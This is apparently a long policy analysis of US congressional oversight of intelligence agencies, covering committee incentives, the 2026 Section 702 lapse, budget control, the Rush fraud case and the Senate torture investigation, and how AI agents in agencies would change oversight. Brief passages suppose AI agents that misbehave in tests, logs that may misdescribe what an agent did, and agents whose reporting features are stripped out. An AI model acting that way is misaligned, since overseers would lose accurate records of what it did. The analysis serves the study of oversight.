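Zegart also argues that powerful members increasingly avoid the committees. She counted members as powerful if they were party leaders, led another committee or sat on one of the most powerful committees, such as Appropriations. Their share of the Senate intelligence committee fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007. But it was only 35% in 1977, so the fall looks more like a return to normal after an unusual peak than a long decline. Her argument fits the House better, where the share fell from 46% in 1978 to 25% in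 2007.

### Term limits and inexperience

Few members arrive knowing anything about intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had worked for an intelligence agency, whereas typically at least a third of armed services committee members have been in the military. New members therefore have to learn on the job, and Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said learning the basics usually took half of an eight-year term on the committee.

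Eight years was the limit in both chambers for most of the committees' history. Zegart compared how many members of each committee served for ten years or more between 1975 and 2008:

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

These numbers show the effect of the term limits, but they don't show that members wanted to leave. Better evidence is that most members of the House committee stayed for four years or less, when the rules generally allowed eight. Some of them presumably lost their seats, but others must have preferred a committee that could do more for their districts.

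The usual justification for term limits on the intelligence committees is that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart doubts this, because the same worry should apply to the Armed Services committees, which have no limits. Around 2008, only five of Congress's 52 committees had term limits. She thinks the limits last because they let members move on to more rewarding work. But the case for these limits is stronger than she allows, because intelligence committee members hear mostly from the agencies, while Armed Services members regularly hear from outside experts and critics who contradict the Pentagon.

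The Senate abolished its limit on how long members can serve on the intelligence committee in 2004. The House still had one in 2022, when Zegart complained in an interview with Farrell that members had to leave just as they had learned the acronyms of all 18 agencies. The House has exempted the committee's chair and ranking member. Because the limit is a House rule and not a law, the new Democratic majority could drop it in January without the approval of the Senate or the president.

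Longer service would help less with AI than with other parts of the job. A member who joined the House committee in January 2019 would complete eight years in January 2027, nearly half of them before the release of ChatGPT. What that member learned about AI in the early years would be of little use now. But years of hearings also teach members how officials avoid awkward questions and which records an agency keeps, and that knowledge stays useful.

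### Scandal, partisanship and blame

Serving on an intelligence committee can make a politician's career. Adam Schiff became nationally known as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee when it led the 2019 impeachment inquiry into President Trump. After Republicans won the House, they removed Schiff from the committee and later censured him. He used the censure to raise money from supporters, and in 2024 California elected him to the Senate.

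Schiff's case doesn't refute Zegart, because he became famous for investigating a president, not for checking whether the agencies did their work well. But it suggests that she underestimated the influence of parties. In 2011 she predicted that oversight would not improve under President Obama, arguing that all legislators face the same electoral incentives whichever party is in charge. But members of the president's party now have a strong reason to avoid embarrassing the president, while the other party's members have a strong reason to try. That would explain why the committees did so little in 2025 and 2026 and why Jim Himes promises investigations in 2027.

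Partisan scrutiny is better than none, but it concentrates on subjects that can hurt a president, such as retaliatory firings, rather than technical faults, such as a translation model that garbles one dialect of Farsi. Partisan scrutiny also makes officials less willing to admit mistakes to a committee that might use them in a campaign. Zegart told Farrell that partisan oversight undermines trust, which she considers what an intelligence service needs most in a democracy. She also credited the Senate committee with staying bipartisan.

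Anderson adds that members can lose votes by learning too much. The administration can leak news of a successful operation and take the credit, but members who heard about an operation beforehand share the blame if it becomes a scandal. He cites Nancy Pelosi, who struggled to explain what the CIA had told her about waterboarding, an interrogation method that simulates drowning. He says there is anecdotal evidence that committee members prefer their briefings to be infrequent, general and unrecorded.

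Suppose the CIA briefs a committee member on a new AI system that will choose which informants' reports deserve follow-up. The member can spend weeks pressing for test results or can ask a few polite questions. The table shows roughly how each choice would affect the member's career.

| What happens | Member who pressed hard | Member who asked little |
|---|---|---|
| The system works | No public credit, and perhaps complaints about delay | No cost |
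| It fails, and the failure stays secret | No public credit | No cost |
| It fails, and the press finds out | Credit, but only if someone reveals what was said in the briefing | Some blame, with the excuse that the briefing was vague |

A member gains from pressing an agency hard only in the last case, and only if the record becomes public. A member who cares about the country's security might do it anyway, and some clearly do, but the incentives discourage it.

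### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress's handling of Section 702 in 2026 is a good test of the theory because voters did notice this intelligence program. Under Section 702, the agencies collect the messages of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad each year. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The agencies also pick up messages between those foreigners and Americans, and critics want officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. In 2024, a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

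Himes met protesters who objected to the surveillance program when he went to speak to constituents in Westport, Connecticut, in spring 2026. A challenger for his seat also questioned him about it, according to Connecticut Public's *CT's Himes at odds with some Democrats, constituents over surveillance law* (2026). More than a hundred groups had asked party leaders for reforms. Himes answered that he regularly received legally required reports on misuse of the program, and that none had shown deliberate political misuse under Trump. The protesters had no way to check this.

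The program's abuses included improper FBI searches related to Black Lives Matter protesters and members of Congress. FBI searches for Americans' information then fell from 119,000 in 2022 to just over 7,400 in 2025. Congress passed some reforms in between, so public pressure may have helped.

The law was due to expire on April 20. Congress extended it by ten days, and on April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a longer renewal, with Himes (2026) in favor. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take up that bill and passed a 45-day extension instead.

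Then Gabbard resigned as Director of National Intelligence, and Trump named Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director. Pulte had no intelligence experience, and an acting director doesn't need a Senate vote. According to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026), every Democratic senator but one then voted against taking up the renewal, including some, such as Warner, who had supported the program. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined them.

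Himes also changed sides, telling Connecticut Public (2026) that he would not extend the program into a period when Pulte "could abuse it". According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), the House failed to pass a short extension on June 11 as members left for a recess. The law expired the next day. Trump made a deal harder by refusing to back a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated voting bill (Viviani, *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026).

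Members could let the law expire partly because doing so would not immediately stop collection, and so would not give voters someone to blame. A court approves the program's rules once a year, and collection may continue until the current approval runs out on March 17, 2027.

*American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a Bulwark opinion piece by a drafter of the 2004 intelligence reform law, called Congress "AWOL". It complained that Pulte was running the agencies without a hearing, and that in his first week he had fired appointees close to Gabbard and sent dozens of borrowed staff back to their own agencies. This criticism is unfair to the Democrats, at least on the appointment. The president needed some of their votes for the renewal, and withholding them was one of the few ways the Democrats, as the minority, could penalize him for choosing Pulte.

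Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent job, then called off his confirmation hearing on the morning it was due. The hearing took place on July 15, and the Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28 by 51 votes to 47, on party lines. With Pulte gone, Himes and Warner went back to supporting renewal of the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress begins. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing that plan. The law had still not been renewed on November 20, when Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, quoted Senator Ron Wyden saying he had never felt so close to real reform.

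Voters and lobby groups clearly can care about intelligence, so Zegart's theory needs an exception for programs like Section 702. But that program affects Americans' own messages, journalists and courts have revealed a good deal about it, and it expires unless Congress renews it. Few intelligence programs have all three features. The event that changed votes in June was a public appointment, which members could judge without reading anything secret. Himes went from yes to no and back to yes in seven months, and each time the reason he gave publicly was whether he trusted the people in charge.

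The episode also suggests that voters' attention may not hurt a member much. Himes is about to chair the House committee, whatever the Westport protesters thought of him in the spring.

### Whether AI changes the incentive

Public worry about AI has started to extend to surveillance. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and others wanted Congress to use the Section 702 debate to restrict government purchases of personal data, partly because of what AI could do with it. Himes told Connecticut Public that AI probably needed some oversight and new legislation, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but that it had nothing to do with Section 702, "full stop". He may have meant only the collection itself, since the NSA is exploring AI to sort through what it collects.

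That worry will not necessarily lead members to examine AI inside the agencies. Voters who are anxious about AI are more likely to be thinking about their jobs or their children's chatbots than about a CIA assessment. A member can get full credit from them for a speech or a bill about chatbots, but none for an hour spent on an agency's classified test results.

The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for AI that is hard to understand and that secret agencies use out of public view. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), a review of her book of that name, describes how the double black box makes fire alarms even less likely. Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which failures to investigate. Automation could also leave fewer people to complain. If four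 officers and a set of AI agents do work that once took forty officers, the agency has thirty-six fewer people who might notice something wrong and tell an inspector general.

The companies that supply the AI could also raise alarms. Anthropic in effect did so when it refused the Pentagon's terms for Claude and the dispute became public. A spy satellite's manufacturer would be unlikely to do that. But Patel doubts technology companies will restrain the agencies, because the companies want the government to buy more AI and often warn that regulation would slow innovation. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might also discourage other suppliers from doing the same.

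Competition with China may discourage members from speaking up more than secrecy does. Deeks points out that both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war, which leaves Congress with little interest in oversight. A member who demands six more months of testing for an AI system can expect to hear that China isn't waiting. Everyone at the agency will know that the member caused the delay, even though nobody may ever learn which mistakes the testing prevented.

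The rivalry with China also gives members a reason to want AI that works. A member who fears China should want to know how an analyst's use of a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Some scrutiny happens without pressure from voters. The Senate committee put several AI reporting rules into its fiscal 2027 bill, although few voters will hear of them. Public objections have also occasionally led agencies to change their plans for AI. Patel notes that Deeks found two such cases.

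Anderson sees more hope in the executive branch's incentives than in Congress's. An administration planning something risky can protect itself by telling Congress in detail beforehand, so that both branches share the blame if it goes wrong. According to some accounts, Leon Panetta understood this as CIA director and insisted on full briefings so that congressional leaders could not later deny what they knew. A director who planned to let AI agents contact foreign engineers might, for the same reason, tell the committees how often the agents had misbehaved in tests. Members who had heard those figures could no longer claim that the briefing was vague.

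## Control over intelligence money

When an intelligence committee dislikes what an agency is doing, it can threaten to cut the agency's budget. The threat is weak because the intelligence committees only authorize spending. The appropriations committees provide the money, and their defense subcommittees handle the intelligence budget along with the Pentagon's. An agency that loses an argument with the intelligence committees can take it to the appropriations committees.

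### How agencies get around the committees

The same division exists in other fields, but the disputes there are public. When John McCain was the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, he could attack an item in the defense spending bill on the Senate floor and offer an amendment to remove it. If an agency had secretly bypassed him, everyone would find out, and he could punish it later.

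The same maneuver is hard to see in intelligence. Suppose the Senate Intelligence Committee spends months studying a program and decides to end it. Officials who want to keep the program quietly ask the appropriators for the money. The appropriators have little time and no interest groups or reporters to tell them what is wrong with it, so they agree. The Intelligence Committee can't describe the program in public, and its last resort is to hold up the whole defense bill, which also pays the troops. An aide who raised that option with Zegart dismissed it at once.

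Lee Hamilton said that when he chaired the House committee, agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him in this way. Tim Roemer, another former member, complained that officials had to persuade only "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee."

The House committee authorizes both the National Intelligence Program and the separate Military Intelligence Program. The Senate committee authorizes only the national program and can make only informal recommendations on the military one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

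### The satellite that survived two votes

In 2004 Jay Rockefeller, then the Senate committee's vice chairman, made one of these disputes public. He told the Senate of his "strenuous objection" to a major secret purchase, which he called "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". The committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end the program, but the appropriations committees had overruled it.

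The New York Times reported that the program was a spy satellite whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. It could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

The authorizers lost this case even though it should have been easy to win. The program was enormous, its cost had nearly doubled, its problems were easy to understand, and the two parties agreed. But the public has heard mainly from the authorizers, and the appropriators may have had good reasons that they couldn't explain without revealing what the satellite could do.

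The authorizers do sometimes win eventually. A committee aide told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years, and that two of them had ended. Asked how long the programs had kept their funding despite the objections, the aide said "longer than they should have". In 2007 Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, reportedly canceled a satellite program, probably the one Rockefeller had attacked. If so, ending it took a decision by the executive branch.

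### Twenty minutes for the intelligence budget

The appropriators have the final word on intelligence spending but little time to examine it. Senator Kit Bond said the Senate's defense subcommittee usually needed "about twenty minutes" to mark up the entire intelligence bill, less than the intelligence committee spent debating a single issue. Bond knew both sides, since he was vice chairman of the intelligence committee and also sat on the defense subcommittee. Aides do most of the work before a markup begins, so twenty minutes may understate the scrutiny, but Zegart's figures for fiscal 2010 support his complaint:

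| Senate appropriations subcommittee | Budget | Senators | Professional staff | Budget per senator | Budget per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $636.3 billion | 19 | 7 | $33.5 billion | $90.9 billion |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education | $163.1 billion | 14 | 2 | $11.7 billion | $81.6 billion |
| Homeland Security | $42.9 billion | 15 | 3 | $2.9 billion | $14.3 billion |
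| Agriculture | $24.0 billion | 16 | 3 | $1.5 billion | $8.0 billion |

The defense subcommittee's senators had by far the most money to oversee, but its staff did not have much more to oversee than the staff who handled labor and health. Dollars are also a crude measure of work, since a $5 million covert program may deserve more attention than a $5 billion aircraft order.

The bill has grown since. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, puts the fiscal 2027 version at nearly $1.1 trillion. Seven staff members would each have to cover about $157 billion. The $81.9 billion request for the National Intelligence Program equals about 7% of the bill, so even a diligent appropriator has reason to spend most of their time on the rest.

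### Why Congress keeps the two powers apart

Before the 9/11 attacks, the Hart-Rudman Commission on national security proposed giving the intelligence committees the power to appropriate money as well as authorize spending. The 9/11 Commission later proposed the same change. When Zegart wrote, about ten years after the attacks, only one such proposal had come to a vote in either chamber, and the Senate had rejected it 73 to 24.

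Mike DeWine was the only member of the Senate Appropriations Committee who voted for the change. He also sat on the Intelligence Committee, so he would have kept the power that his colleagues stood to lose. An aide joked that appropriators were a third party in Congress, alongside Democrats and Republicans.

The appropriators were protecting their territory, but their position has better arguments behind it. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that a merger would separate intelligence programs from the military operations they support. A merger would also remove a check within Congress, because a committee that had championed a program for years would decide by itself how much to spend on it. In the satellite case, the appropriators saved a program that the authorizers thought was bad, but another time they might stop a bad one that the authorizers favored.

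Some intelligence officials also like having their money inside the defense budget, where it has been since 1952. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* describes intelligence programs as "largely contained, but not identified" there. The officials believe this has protected their budget from cuts and let it grow without much notice.

Congress has tried weaker remedies. In 2004 the Senate voted to create an appropriations subcommittee just for intelligence, but the defense subcommittee opposed it, and as of 2018 the Senate had not put the plan into effect. A 2007 agreement let aides from the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees attend each other's intelligence hearings, and let some intelligence committee aides comment on the spending bill before a vote. Bond called the agreement "weak". The House set up a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee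 members that year, but its recommendations were not binding. In 2011 the House abolished the panel and instead let three appropriators attend the House Intelligence Committee's hearings.

These arrangements make it harder for an agency to give the two committees different accounts, but they don't give the authorizers a vote on the money.

### The CIA's contingency reserve

Congress also gives the CIA some money before anyone knows what it will pay for. Section 504 of the National Security Act normally lets agencies spend only on intelligence activities that Congress has specifically authorized. As an exception, the CIA's director can use the agency's Reserve for Contingencies for an activity that no bill mentions, after notifying the intelligence and appropriations committees.

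The reserve exists because a president may want a covert action to start within days, while the budget takes most of a year. Defenders of small briefings suggest refusing to refill the reserve as a remedy, but this would also take money away from future operations the committees might support, and the appropriators would have to agree.

AI could further weaken Congress's control over intelligence money, because a spending limit restrains an agency less as its operations get cheaper. If the CIA had a reserve of $100 million and each covert action cost $20 million when people ran it, the agency would have to ask Congress for more money after five operations. If AI agents could run similar operations for $2 million each, it could run 50 before it had to ask. These figures are invented, and the size of the real reserve is secret.

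### The Rush case

David Rush, a senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to wire fraud on October 6, 2026, in a case that showed how much a single official could spend by invoking secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026) puts the government's loss at about $194 million.

*Former CIA official with Top Secret clearance admits to $194 million fraud* (Gioino, 2026) describes court papers on how the fraud worked. Around October 2025, Rush began inventing secret programs. One that supposedly needed luxury houses in Florida was a special access program, which has extra limits on who may know about it. Rush's job let him both decide what a program required and approve the money, so in effect he approved his own requests. He held fake briefings to admit contractors to the program and had one of them sign a nondisclosure agreement.

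A government contractor, acting on Rush's instructions, paid roughly $145 million to a company set up for him. The payments ran from November 2025 until the following March. The company billed for "consulting" and bought property in Palm Beach and Hobe Sound. When a CIA contracting official questioned the spending, Rush said the official had no "need to know".

For his other invented program, Rush persuaded a subcontractor to buy 298 gold bars, which cost the government about $46 million. FBI agents found all of them at his home in May. In June, his lawyer called the gold "basically a nonissue" and said Rush had obtained it properly, according to the Associated Press' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026). A judge will sentence Rush on January 28, 2027.

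The CIA discovered the crimes in an internal investigation and told the FBI, so its own controls eventually worked. The public record does not show that either intelligence committee noticed anything. The $194 million involved would have been hard to notice in a budget total, since it is about a quarter of one percent of the national intelligence request.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says its fiscal 2027 bill would require agencies to notify the intelligence committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution. The committees would then learn of a case like Rush's, but only after the agency had caught the employee.

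### Undocumented spending and failed audits

The House committee used the Rush case to argue for tighter financial rules. In July 2026 it approved its own fiscal 2027 bill, which would bar agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

According to the bill, budget documents leave out a "significant" amount of intelligence funding, and agencies do not report enough about this money during the year. The bill does not publicly state the amount. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the bill would require agencies to give Congress the "full, complete, and accurate cost" of every program, project and activity.

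The bill also says that only one part of the intelligence community has ever had a clean audit, although the law has required annual audited accounts since 2014. A clean audit means that the auditors found the accounts reliable, not that the agency spent the money well. An agency can fail an audit because of old software and missing receipts, even if nobody stole anything. But a committee can't rely on accounts that auditors found unreliable.

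It is uncertain whether these rules would have exposed Rush. His programs did not exist, so a complete list of real ones would not have included them. An auditor might have caught him by picking one of the "consulting" bills and asking what the consultants had produced, unless the auditor accepted that the answer was too secret to share.

### How AI looks in a budget

No public document shows how the agencies' classified budgets record AI spending. The House bill would "significantly" increase funding for the most advanced models, but the public text contains no figures. Any account of how AI might affect budget oversight is therefore an inference.

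Legislators are used to counting people and machines. An agency that wants 500 more analysts has to request their salaries and find them desks, and committee members can ask what the analysts will do. The House bill relies on this habit in calling for a count of the full-time staff that agencies assign to open-source intelligence, which draws on public information. For large hardware, the U.S. Code calls for independent cost estimates of major systems and requires detailed budget exhibits for procurement programs with requests of more than $20 million in a year.

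An agency can add AI without either kind of request. Suppose it starts using a model through a broad contract it already has for computing services. At first the model does 1,000 tasks a day at $5 each, or about $1.8 million a year. Two years later it does 40,000 tasks a day, at a cost of $73 million a year. The agency has hired nobody and started no new program. If it pays for the service from its operating budget, it might argue that the $20 million rule for procurement programs does not apply.

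The total might not grow at all. If the price per task fell from $5 to 12.5 cents over those two years, the AI could do forty times as much work, or 40,000 tasks a day, for the same $1.8 million. A committee that watched only spending would miss the increase, even with perfect accounts.

The U.S. Code already partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to describe their base budget, the money for what they already do, in the same detail as new initiatives. An agency that followed this rule properly would have to show growth inside an old contract. The House committee's complaint about undocumented funding suggests that agencies do not currently provide that much detail.

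There is also a good case that AI spending will be easier to follow than spending on people. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they often charge by use, so a bill can show how much work a model did each month. Nobody has a comparable record for human analysts, who may spend a week on a subject without writing it down. An aide could learn more about where an agency's effort went from a dozen AI invoices than from a list of several thousand staff positions.

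This works only if the invoices are specific. An invoice that lists only "cloud services, $6 million" is little better than Rush's bills for consulting. An agency that reaches a model through a contractor may never see the supplier's figures. The committees could use the classified annex to their annual bill to ask for AI spending by model and by mission, along with the number of tasks. Aides could make that request without understanding how the models work.

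Even with good figures, the committees would need a believable threat to cut funding. They can credibly propose to cancel a satellite before launch because the agency can carry on with the satellites it has. But if an agency has replaced its translators with a model, cutting the model's budget would leave nobody to translate the intercepts. Neither the authorizers nor the appropriators are likely to do that, and the agency will know it. The committees would have more leverage before the translators were let go.

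## What a full committee investigation required

A committee that can't credibly threaten an agency's budget can still investigate the agency. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's most ambitious investigation was its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), which examined how the CIA detained and interrogated suspected terrorists after the September 11 attacks. Dianne Feinstein, who became the committee's chairman in 2009, called it the most comprehensive oversight report in the committee's history in her foreword.

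The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding, slamming detainees against walls and keeping them awake for up to seven and a half days. It was using these techniques by August 2002, and the committee published its account of them in December 2014.

### From small briefings to a newspaper story

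The CIA first told the committee's leaders about the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information. The CIA didn't answer, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January.

Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat from 2003, fared no better. He spoke after Feinstein (2014) in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* and described White House briefings that consisted of 45 minutes with a flip chart. After one of them, officials told him and the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, not to talk to each other in the car. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents, and the CIA refused.

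The full committee first heard about the techniques on September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush disclosed the program to the public. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

The committee might have stopped there, but in December 2007 The New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The agency had destroyed them in 2005, over the objections of the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence. Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee he would have handed over the tapes if it had asked, but the committee had not known they existed. He offered the CIA's cables about the interrogations instead, calling them "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes.

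Rockefeller, now chairman, sent two aides to read the cables. They were Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, and Alissa Starzak, a former CIA lawyer, according to the South China Morning Post. They worked nights and weekends for many months, and early in 2009 they reported treatment far harsher than Hayden had described. On March 5, 2009, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

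### Six million pages in a rented building

The committee wanted the CIA to send the records to its own offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, would provide them only at a building the CIA leased in northern Virginia. Under the terms Feinstein (2014) described in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, the committee got a separate computer network, which CIA technicians would maintain without sharing its contents with the rest of the agency. Contractors read every document several times before the committee's staff could see it. The documents arrived with no index, so the staff asked the CIA for a search tool.

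The CIA eventually provided more than 6.2 million pages. Four people did most of the committee's work, with help from about sixteen others. To read everything, each of the four would have had to read roughly 1,700 pages every weekday from early 2009 to late 2012. They must have relied heavily on searching, which made the CIA's search tool very important.

In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal inquiry into the destroyed tapes to cover the interrogations. Anything CIA employees told the committee might now expose them to prosecution, and the agency would not order them to talk. Kit Bond, the committee's vice chairman, pulled the Republican staff out of the study, and the Democratic staff continued with documents alone.

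The CIA put the cost at more than $40 million, which is the figure usually cited. Good Morning America reported that Feinstein said the agency had caused the vast majority of that cost by insisting on the separate building, the network and the contractors. A CIA spokesman later told VICE News that a significant part of the contractor's bill had nothing to do with the Senate's review. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what an investigation has to cost.

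### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents or pages on two occasions. The CIA personnel first denied this, then blamed the contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it. The White House denied giving the order. The CIA apologized in May.

That year the staff also used the search tool to find drafts of an internal CIA review, written for Panetta, that acknowledged serious wrongdoing. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the network too. The committee approved its study 9 to 6 in December 2012. In its June 2013 response, the CIA disputed points that its internal review had accepted. The staff had printed part of that review and took the copy to a safe in the committee's offices.

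On January 15, 2014, John Brennan, now the CIA director, told Feinstein that his agency had searched the committee's side of the network to find out whether the staff had the review. The CIA's inspector general referred the search to the Justice Department. The agency's acting general counsel then reported the committee's staff to the department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer in the unit that ran the interrogation program, and his name appears in the study more than 1,600 times. Feinstein called his report a potential effort to intimidate the staff. In July, the inspector general concluded that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized.

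The committee and the administration spent the rest of the year arguing over what to black out. On December 9, 2014, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full study, with 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes, stayed classified. Rockefeller complained that the White House was still withholding more than 9,000 documents.

### What Congress had been told

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House, the Justice Department and its own inspector general. The table compares some of what officials told Congress with what the committee found in the agency's records.

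| What CIA officials said | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| The agency had held fewer than 100 detainees | It had held at least 119, and at least 26 of them did not meet its own standard for detention |
| The techniques did minimal harm, and interrogators applied them in a clinical way | Waterboarding caused convulsions and vomiting, and at least five detainees had disturbing hallucinations during long periods without sleep |
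| CIA interrogations were nothing like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq | Officers at one prison kept detainees shackled in complete darkness, with a bucket for a toilet |
| The techniques had stopped plots and led to captures | None of 20 prominent examples held up |

The CIA (2014) accepted much of this. It agreed that it had been unprepared, had never properly analyzed whether the techniques worked, and had let the contractors who designed them help judge the results. It also admitted that some of its statements about the program had been inaccurate, but denied misleading anyone deliberately. It maintained that the program as a whole had produced unique intelligence, and said it was impossible to know whether it could have gotten the same intelligence by other means.

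The committee's Republicans argued in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) that, after harsh interrogation, the first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, gave information that helped the CIA capture a senior al-Qaeda figure. They complained that the staff had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, although the program had involved hundreds of government employees. They added that the study made no recommendations and came years after President Obama had ended the program.

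Both the Republicans and the CIA objected most strongly to the lack of interviews. *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014), issued the day the study was released, said that talking to the officers involved would have given members valuable context. The Republicans pointed out that Holder closed the criminal inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted, so there had been time to call witnesses. Feinstein answered that the study was largely finished by then. The staff had also used records of interviews that the inspector general conducted while the program was running, including with George Tenet, the director who started it.

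Interviews would probably not have changed the findings on the number of detainees or the conditions in the cells, which the CIA's own records document. They might have helped with the harder question of whether officials lied. A cable can prove that a statement to Congress was false, but it seldom shows whether the speaker believed it. Hayden became director in 2006, after nearly all the detainees had arrived, and he relied on what his subordinates told him. In 2003 the agency's leaders admitted to the inspector general that they knew little or nothing about what was happening at the prison code-named COBALT, which held more than half of the detainees. Some wrongly believed that nobody used the enhanced techniques there.

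An agency head who testifies about AI agents could be in the same position. The committee learned what happened at COBALT because other people at the CIA did know, and some of them had left a record.

### What the investigators relied on

Most of the evidence came from the cables officers sent to headquarters about what they had done to each detainee, and from their emails and chat messages about it. The committee learned little about detentions that officers had barely documented. Officers at COBALT kept almost no detailed records in 2002, and the committee doubts that anyone will ever be able to give a full account of the detentions there.

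AI agents could leave a far better record. Software can log every search, message and instruction automatically, even at a badly run site with an inexperienced officer in charge, as COBALT was. It could also record when headquarters opened a report, which would help to settle who knew what. (Whether such a log accurately describes what an agent did is a separate problem, which the next section discusses.)

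An agency whose AI agents took 400,000 steps a day would log as many steps in 16 days as there were pages in the CIA investigation, about 6.3 million. But the committee's staff could use AI to read the logs. If 100 copies of a model each read one page a second, they would get through that many pages in less than 18 hours. People would still have to check what the models found, but a small staff could ask far more questions than Jones and his colleagues could.

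The staff would need to run those models on a computer the agency didn't control. In the CIA investigation, the agency chose the building, ran the network and supplied the search tool. It used its access to remove documents and look through the committee's files. An agency that also supplied the AI could see every question the staff asked and limit what the AI could find. The staff had protected the internal review by printing it and locking it in a safe. They could not do that with millions of steps, so the committee would need its own secure storage.

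Some officers also objected in writing, which gave investigators leads and showed that people had seen the problem at the time. One interrogator called the program a "train wreak" and wrote that he planned to get off before it happened, according to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014). But the head of the CIA's counterterrorism operations told officers at one site to stop speculating in cables about whether their activities were legal, and some supervisors told staff not to put their concerns in writing.

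An agency could build AI agents that report every doubtful order to the inspector general. An agent has no career to protect, so in principle it could object more reliably than a person. But whoever writes the agents' instructions could remove that feature from every copy at once, whereas the CIA's managers never succeeded in silencing all of their officers. If the agency kept the old instructions, a committee could compare them with the new ones and see exactly what someone had removed, which would be better evidence than an officer's memory of a conversation. If it didn't keep them, nobody outside the agency would know why the objections had stopped.

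An investigation depends on records being kept after they are created. The CIA kept the cables but destroyed the tapes. Somebody had to decide to destroy them, and emails recorded that decision. AI logs could disappear without any such decision, because a contractor's system might delete them after 90 days to save space. Preventing this would be fairly cheap, since software can send the inspector general a copy of each log as the AI agent works.

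The investigation also needed people who would stay with it. Jones worked on it for about seven years and wrote thousands of pages of its report. Someone who had spent less time on the records might not have noticed that the CIA's official response contradicted its own internal review. AI can save an investigator a lot of reading, but an aide who leaves after two years still takes most of their knowledge of the case with them.

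Finally, members had to be willing to fight for the study. Feinstein fought the CIA for years while a president of her own party mostly backed the agency. A former deputy staff director of the committee, writing in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, judged the result "poisonous" for both the committee and the CIA, and thought it had derailed Feinstein's efforts to rebuild the committee. She also nearly ran out of time. Richard Burr, who had signed the Republicans' objections, became chairman in 2015, so a few more weeks of argument about redactions could have left him to decide whether to publish.

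AI can't replace that kind of commitment, and might give members less reason to make it. The 14–1 vote in 2009 came after senators read about a man the CIA had interrogated around the clock for 17 days. They would probably react less strongly to the hypothetical model that understated militia attacks, even if its mistake eventually killed more people.

### Seven years is a long time for an AI system

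The investigation took seven years from the first look at the cables to the published summary. A seven-year inquiry ending today would have started in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

The NSA moved from one Mythos model to the next within about two months, which suggests that agencies can change models quickly. The table uses a slower pace of one replacement every six months to show how many models an agency would go through during each stage of an investigation as long as the Senate committee's.

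| Stage | Length | Replacements | Could AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the first cables, December 2007 to March 2009 | 15 months | 2 or 3 | Yes, a great deal |
| Reviewing the records and writing the study, to December 2012 | 45 months | 7 or 8 | Yes, if the agency hands over the records promptly |
| Comments, disputes and declassification, to December 2014 | 24 months | 4 | Not much |

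Even if AI cut the first two stages from five years to three months, the whole inquiry would still take more than two years. By the time the committee published its findings, the agency would have replaced the model under investigation four times. The Republicans complained that the CIA study came too late to inform policy, and that complaint would be harder to answer if the study were of one AI model.

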